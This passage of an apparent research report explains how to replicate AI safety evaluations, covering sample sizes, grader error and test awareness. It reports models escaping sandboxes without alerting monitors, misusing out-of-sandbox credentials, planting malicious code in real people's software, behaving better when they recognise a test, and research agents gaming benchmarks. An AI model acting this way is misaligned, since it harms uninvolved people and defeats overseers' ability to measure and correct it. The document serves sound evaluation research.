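| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |

DeepSeek's GPQA score was accurate, but the wider set of tests did not support its claim to match Opus 4.6. Checking matched scores on GPQA alone would not have revealed this.

The deficit comes mostly from three of the nine tests, and two of those are private. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or for a harness that suits some models better than others. CAISI, which built PortBench, is a US agency comparing a Chinese model with American ones, so it may not seem neutral to everyone. The third test, on cybersecurity, is also CAISI's own, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

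The ARC-AGI-2 result partly answers this objection, because ARC Prize, a separate nonprofit, created that test, and DeepSeek trailed on it by almost the same amount as on PortBench. Four of the public tests also leave little room for a difference to appear, because both models scored at least 90% on them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which makes the eight-month figure plausible, though the estimate isn't a measurement of this model.

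DeepSeek's weaker results on the private tests don't prove that public questions leaked into its training, because the private tests measure different skills and neither has a matched public version in CAISI's set. CAISI plans to publish a fuller description of PortBench. It could also let a second evaluator run both models on PortBench in a different harness, which would check the result without making the tasks public.

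## Re-running reported safety gains

Replicating a reported safety gain takes many more runs than replicating a capability gain. A capability test usually produces plenty of successes to count, but a safety gain is a fall in the rate of something that should be rare, so most runs contain no failure. Safety claims are also more vulnerable to grading mistakes, which can outnumber the real failures, and to the possibility that a new model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

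### Samples for rare failures

Suppose a developer reports that a new model behaves harmfully in 4% of test scenarios, down from 10% for the old one. If each model faces its own set of scenarios, 90% power requires

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

scenarios per model, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. Detecting the full fall takes about 375. If three quarters of it is real, the new rate is 5.5% and the number rises to 737. If half is real, the new rate is 7% and the number is 1,811. A two-stage study would therefore begin with 737 scenarios per model and add 1,074 if the first result was not significant.

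| Reported fall | All of it real | 75% real | 50% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 4% | 375 | 737 | 1,811 |
| 1% to 0.4% | 4,050 | 7,980 | 19,700 |
| 39% to 3.1% | 22 | 50 | 132 |
| 3.3% to 3.1% | 163,000 | 291,000 | 661,000 |

The first two rows both describe a 60% reduction, but the second starts from a rate one-tenth as high and needs about eleven times as many scenarios.

Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces the number needed only if the models tend to fail on the same ones. If the new model fails only where the old one also fails, 165 scenarios are enough to detect the full fall from 10% to 4%, and 340 are enough to detect half of it. A replicator who doesn't know how much the failures overlap should plan for the larger numbers needed without pairing.

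### Two comparisons for Claude Mythos 5.2

The last two rows of the table come from Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

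Confirming the improvement over Mythos 5 takes few scenarios. The formula gives 22 per model, but it is unreliable when it predicts less than one failure for the new model. Fisher's exact test remains valid for small counts and has about 92% power with 30 scenarios per model.

Separating 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 163,000 scenarios per model. With 1,000 each, the standard error of the difference would be 0.8 points, four times the difference itself. A replication of ordinary size could easily find Opus 5.5 ahead without contradicting Anthropic's figures.

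A replicator could instead test whether Mythos 5.2 is worse than Opus 5.5 by enough to matter. If the true rates are equal, ruling out a 2-point excess with 90% power takes about 1,330 scenarios per model, and ruling out a 1-point excess takes about 5,300. Both sample sizes are for a one-sided 5% test, as in the equivalence tests described earlier.

### What zero failures can show

When a model never misbehaves in a test, as GPT-6 Astra did not with its planted targets, the standard error is no help, but a short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

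(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A model with no failures in 100 runs could therefore still fail 3% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times a day.

The rule assumes independent runs. If a model passes 100 scenarios three times each, the limit is about 1% for those scenarios, but for new scenarios of the same kind it could be as high as 3%.

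Zero failures by the new model is also weak evidence of an improvement when the old model rarely failed. If the new model fails in none of 100 scenarios and the old model fails in three, the difference is not significant (p = 0.25). It would be significant only if the old model failed in at least six.

### Errors by the grader

Developers often use a second language model to decide whether each run contains a failure. Let s be the share of real failures that this grader catches and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. Then

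reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (reported rate − f)/(s − f).

If the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs, true failure rates of 10% and 4% become reported rates of 11.7% and 6.5%. The reported fall is 5.2 points instead of 6. Dividing it by 0.87, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate (s − f), recovers the true fall. The errors also add noise, so the replicator needs 632 scenarios per model instead of 375 to detect the full effect.

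When failures are rare, false alarms distort the reported failure rate more than missed failures do. With this grader, a model that never misbehaved would still have a reported failure rate of 3%.

The correction for the gain works only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. Suppose both models misbehave in 10% of scenarios, and the grader never flags a harmless run. If the grader catches 90% of the old model's failures but only 40% of the new model's, because the new one explains less of what it is doing, the reported rates are 9% and 4%, and the whole gain comes from grader error.

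To estimate s and f, people have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs from each model, preferably without knowing which model produced them. The unflagged sample needs to be large, because if reviewers read 300 unflagged runs and find no missed failure, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still contain one. That matters when the reported rate is only 4%. Where harm leaves a trace, such as a deleted file, a program can check for it directly.

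A replication also needs a rule for counting refusals. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a simulated sandbox test in which it asked models to try to escape. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But AISI left out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If those runs are included, the success rate falls to about 16%. The 45% figure measures the model's ability to escape, while the 16% figure also reflects its willingness to try.

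### A safer model or a recognised test

During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real person uninvolved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common this behaviour was. Each challenge named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

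| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

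The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be luck, but it might not be a safety improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment rather than test awareness. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

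A third possible cause of a low rate is that the model expects the attack to fail. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but this was the main reason GPT-5.5 did not attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might attack more often, and OpenAI's two later models did.

A simple calculation shows how much test awareness could explain. If a model recognises the test in a share w of runs and always behaves well when it does, then

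reported rate = (1 − w) × (rate when it does not recognise the test).

A model that still misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a scenario as a test would therefore score 4% if it recognised 60% of the scenarios, which would account for the entire gain reported in the first example.

Awareness at that level is now realistic. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic has also tried to measure how often such awareness shapes the model's choices, by looking for signs inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card barely estimates whether the awareness made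 the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the published rates for evaluation awareness.

In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained the reasoning model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across tests that differed from the training. About 78 scenarios per model would be enough to detect a fall of that size. But the models' reasoning often included the possibility that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers found experimentally that greater awareness of this reduced covert actions while less awareness increased them. Some of the fall may therefore be due to awareness, in which case re-running the same scenarios would reproduce the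 inflated gain.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that concludes its surroundings are fake may attack targets it would leave alone in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues note that its attacks were out of bounds even within the simulation.

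### Telling the two explanations apart

Comparing the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't can mislead, because a scenario that offers an obvious chance to misbehave may itself make the model suspicious. There may also be too few runs to compare. If a model mentions a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs have no mention, and zero failures in those 40 would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 7.5%.

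Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, according to AISI results reported by 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning may recognise a test without mentioning it.

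It is better to change how recognisable the test is and run both models on both versions. The two explanations then predict different results.

| | Original scenarios | Less recognisable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 10% |
| New model, if it is safer | 4% | 4% |
| New model, if it only recognises the test | 4% | 10% |

The replicator has to run the old model on the new scenarios too, because changing a scenario may make any model more or less likely to misbehave. Detecting the disappearance of a 6-point gain with 90% power then takes about 900 scenarios for each of the four combinations of model and scenario set, compared with 375 per model for detecting the gain itself. If part of the gain is real and part is due to awareness, the study must be larger still.

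Järviniemi and colleagues show one way to vary what a model believes. They took the record of the July incident, stopped it just before the attack, and edited the summary from which Mythos 5 would continue. Up to 16 additions suggested or stated that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Once the summary had about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

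A belief that the target was simulated therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The same method could test a newer model for the opposite effect. If the model misbehaves more as evidence accumulates that the situation is real, then suspicion of a test was holding its rate of misbehaviour down.

The experiment also shows that asking a model what it would do can't replace observing its behavior. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, though, the gap between their answers and their behavior depended on how the question was worded.

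Replicators can vary other conditions as well:

- **The realism of the environment.** A working program instead of a language model that invents the program's output gives the tested model fewer inconsistencies to notice. It still has to be isolated from the real internet.
- **The obstacles.** Making the harmful action easier separates a model that won't do it from one that can't.
- **The kind of task.** If the gain appears in hacking challenges but not in ordinary office work, the new model may have learned to recognise hacking challenges.
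- **The question afterwards.** The replicator can ask the model what the task was for. Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked, although it had rarely raised the possibility while working.

These changes can show whether the gain depends on a particular set of cues, which a developer's own re-run does not show, though they cannot prove that a model is unaware of the test.

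### Ten alignment gains ready for outside replication

Outside replication seems to be rare in this field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. The count also misses replications published after the original paper. Repeating a result matters even within one team. The fall in refusals, for example, appeared clearly in only one of three runs.

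Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make claims in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that are unusually convenient to start with. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

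The score is the share of the remaining gap that the method closes:

(new score − baseline)/(perfect score − baseline).

A fall in failures from 10% to 4% closes 60% of the gap to zero. The measure is sensitive to the baseline, so if the harness had wrongly given the untrained model a 12% failure rate, the same method would appear to close 67%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't score well by improving results on only one.

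For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. If the methods had no effect and each result was equally likely to go either way, all ten would improve about once in 1,000 times. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

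Chen and colleagues warn that the best method's score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be more than 2.5 standard errors above the method's true level. This bias affects their comparison with 28 human researchers, in which the agents' best methods beat the humans' ideas on all seven failures that had human proposals. The humans also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

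The hidden benchmark is more reliable evidence for the top-ranked methods because Chen and colleagues didn't use it to rank them. But they did use it to choose which of those methods to try on larger models and in the Petri audits, so the audits are a less biased test of the methods they chose.

Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent sessions in which monitoring found cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. The true rate could be higher because monitoring may have missed some cheating.

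Outsiders can test most of this with few resources. The code and benchmarks are public, and the agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results. Training ten methods with ten seeds each would take about 50 hours on one graphics processor, plus testing time. A replicator should write new scenarios for each failure, include the untrained model, and use the two-stage sample sizes.

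Chen and colleagues also report that a related agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and that the resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores on the ten failures. Outside researchers can't replicate this result because only Anthropic has the early version.

### Rebuilt incidents with harmless controls

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test whether reported failures, rather than reported gains, recur. From 253 reports of AI agents causing harm, they used other AI agents to build 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Each replication has a control that differs only in lacking the hazard blamed for the harm.

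A coding agent from Replit once deleted a customer's live database. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug in a program whose tests happen to use a live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where the tests used it and in none of the 15 control sessions. An automated check of the final state of the files determines whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion or the agent's own account.

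Across all the replications, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions without it. The tasks were therefore rarely dangerous on their own, and the hazard explains nearly all the harm.

Wang and colleagues report that 89% of the 108 replications reproduced the harm. This figure is generous, because one harmful session with the hazard was enough for a replication to count. They also diagnosed and repaired failed replications, which could only raise the total. To check the building process, they compared the original builds with new ones made without sight of the originals. The new builds led to harm in 11 of 30 sessions, close to the 11 of 33 for the originals.

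Finding no harm in 15 sessions is limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, as Wang and colleagues calculate and the 3/n rule confirms. If the sessions were split evenly among five models, each was tested only three times. Showing that a new model has stopped making one particular mistake would take many more sessions that try to reproduce that mistake.

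The set is better suited to comparing models across all the incidents. Wang and colleagues released it as a benchmark, and running a new model through it costs between $0.54 and $47. Detecting a fall from 33% to 18%, the full range among the five models, would take about 172 unrelated incidents per model if each ran once. The set has only 108 replications, so the replicator would have to compare models on the same incidents and run several sessions per incident. Because the incidents are public, later models may learn to recognise them.

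Matched controls can also test a reported gain from a safeguard. Wang and colleagues found that a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. The reduction therefore came from the warning's content rather than the interruption, which a replicator could not have established by comparing the warning only with no note.
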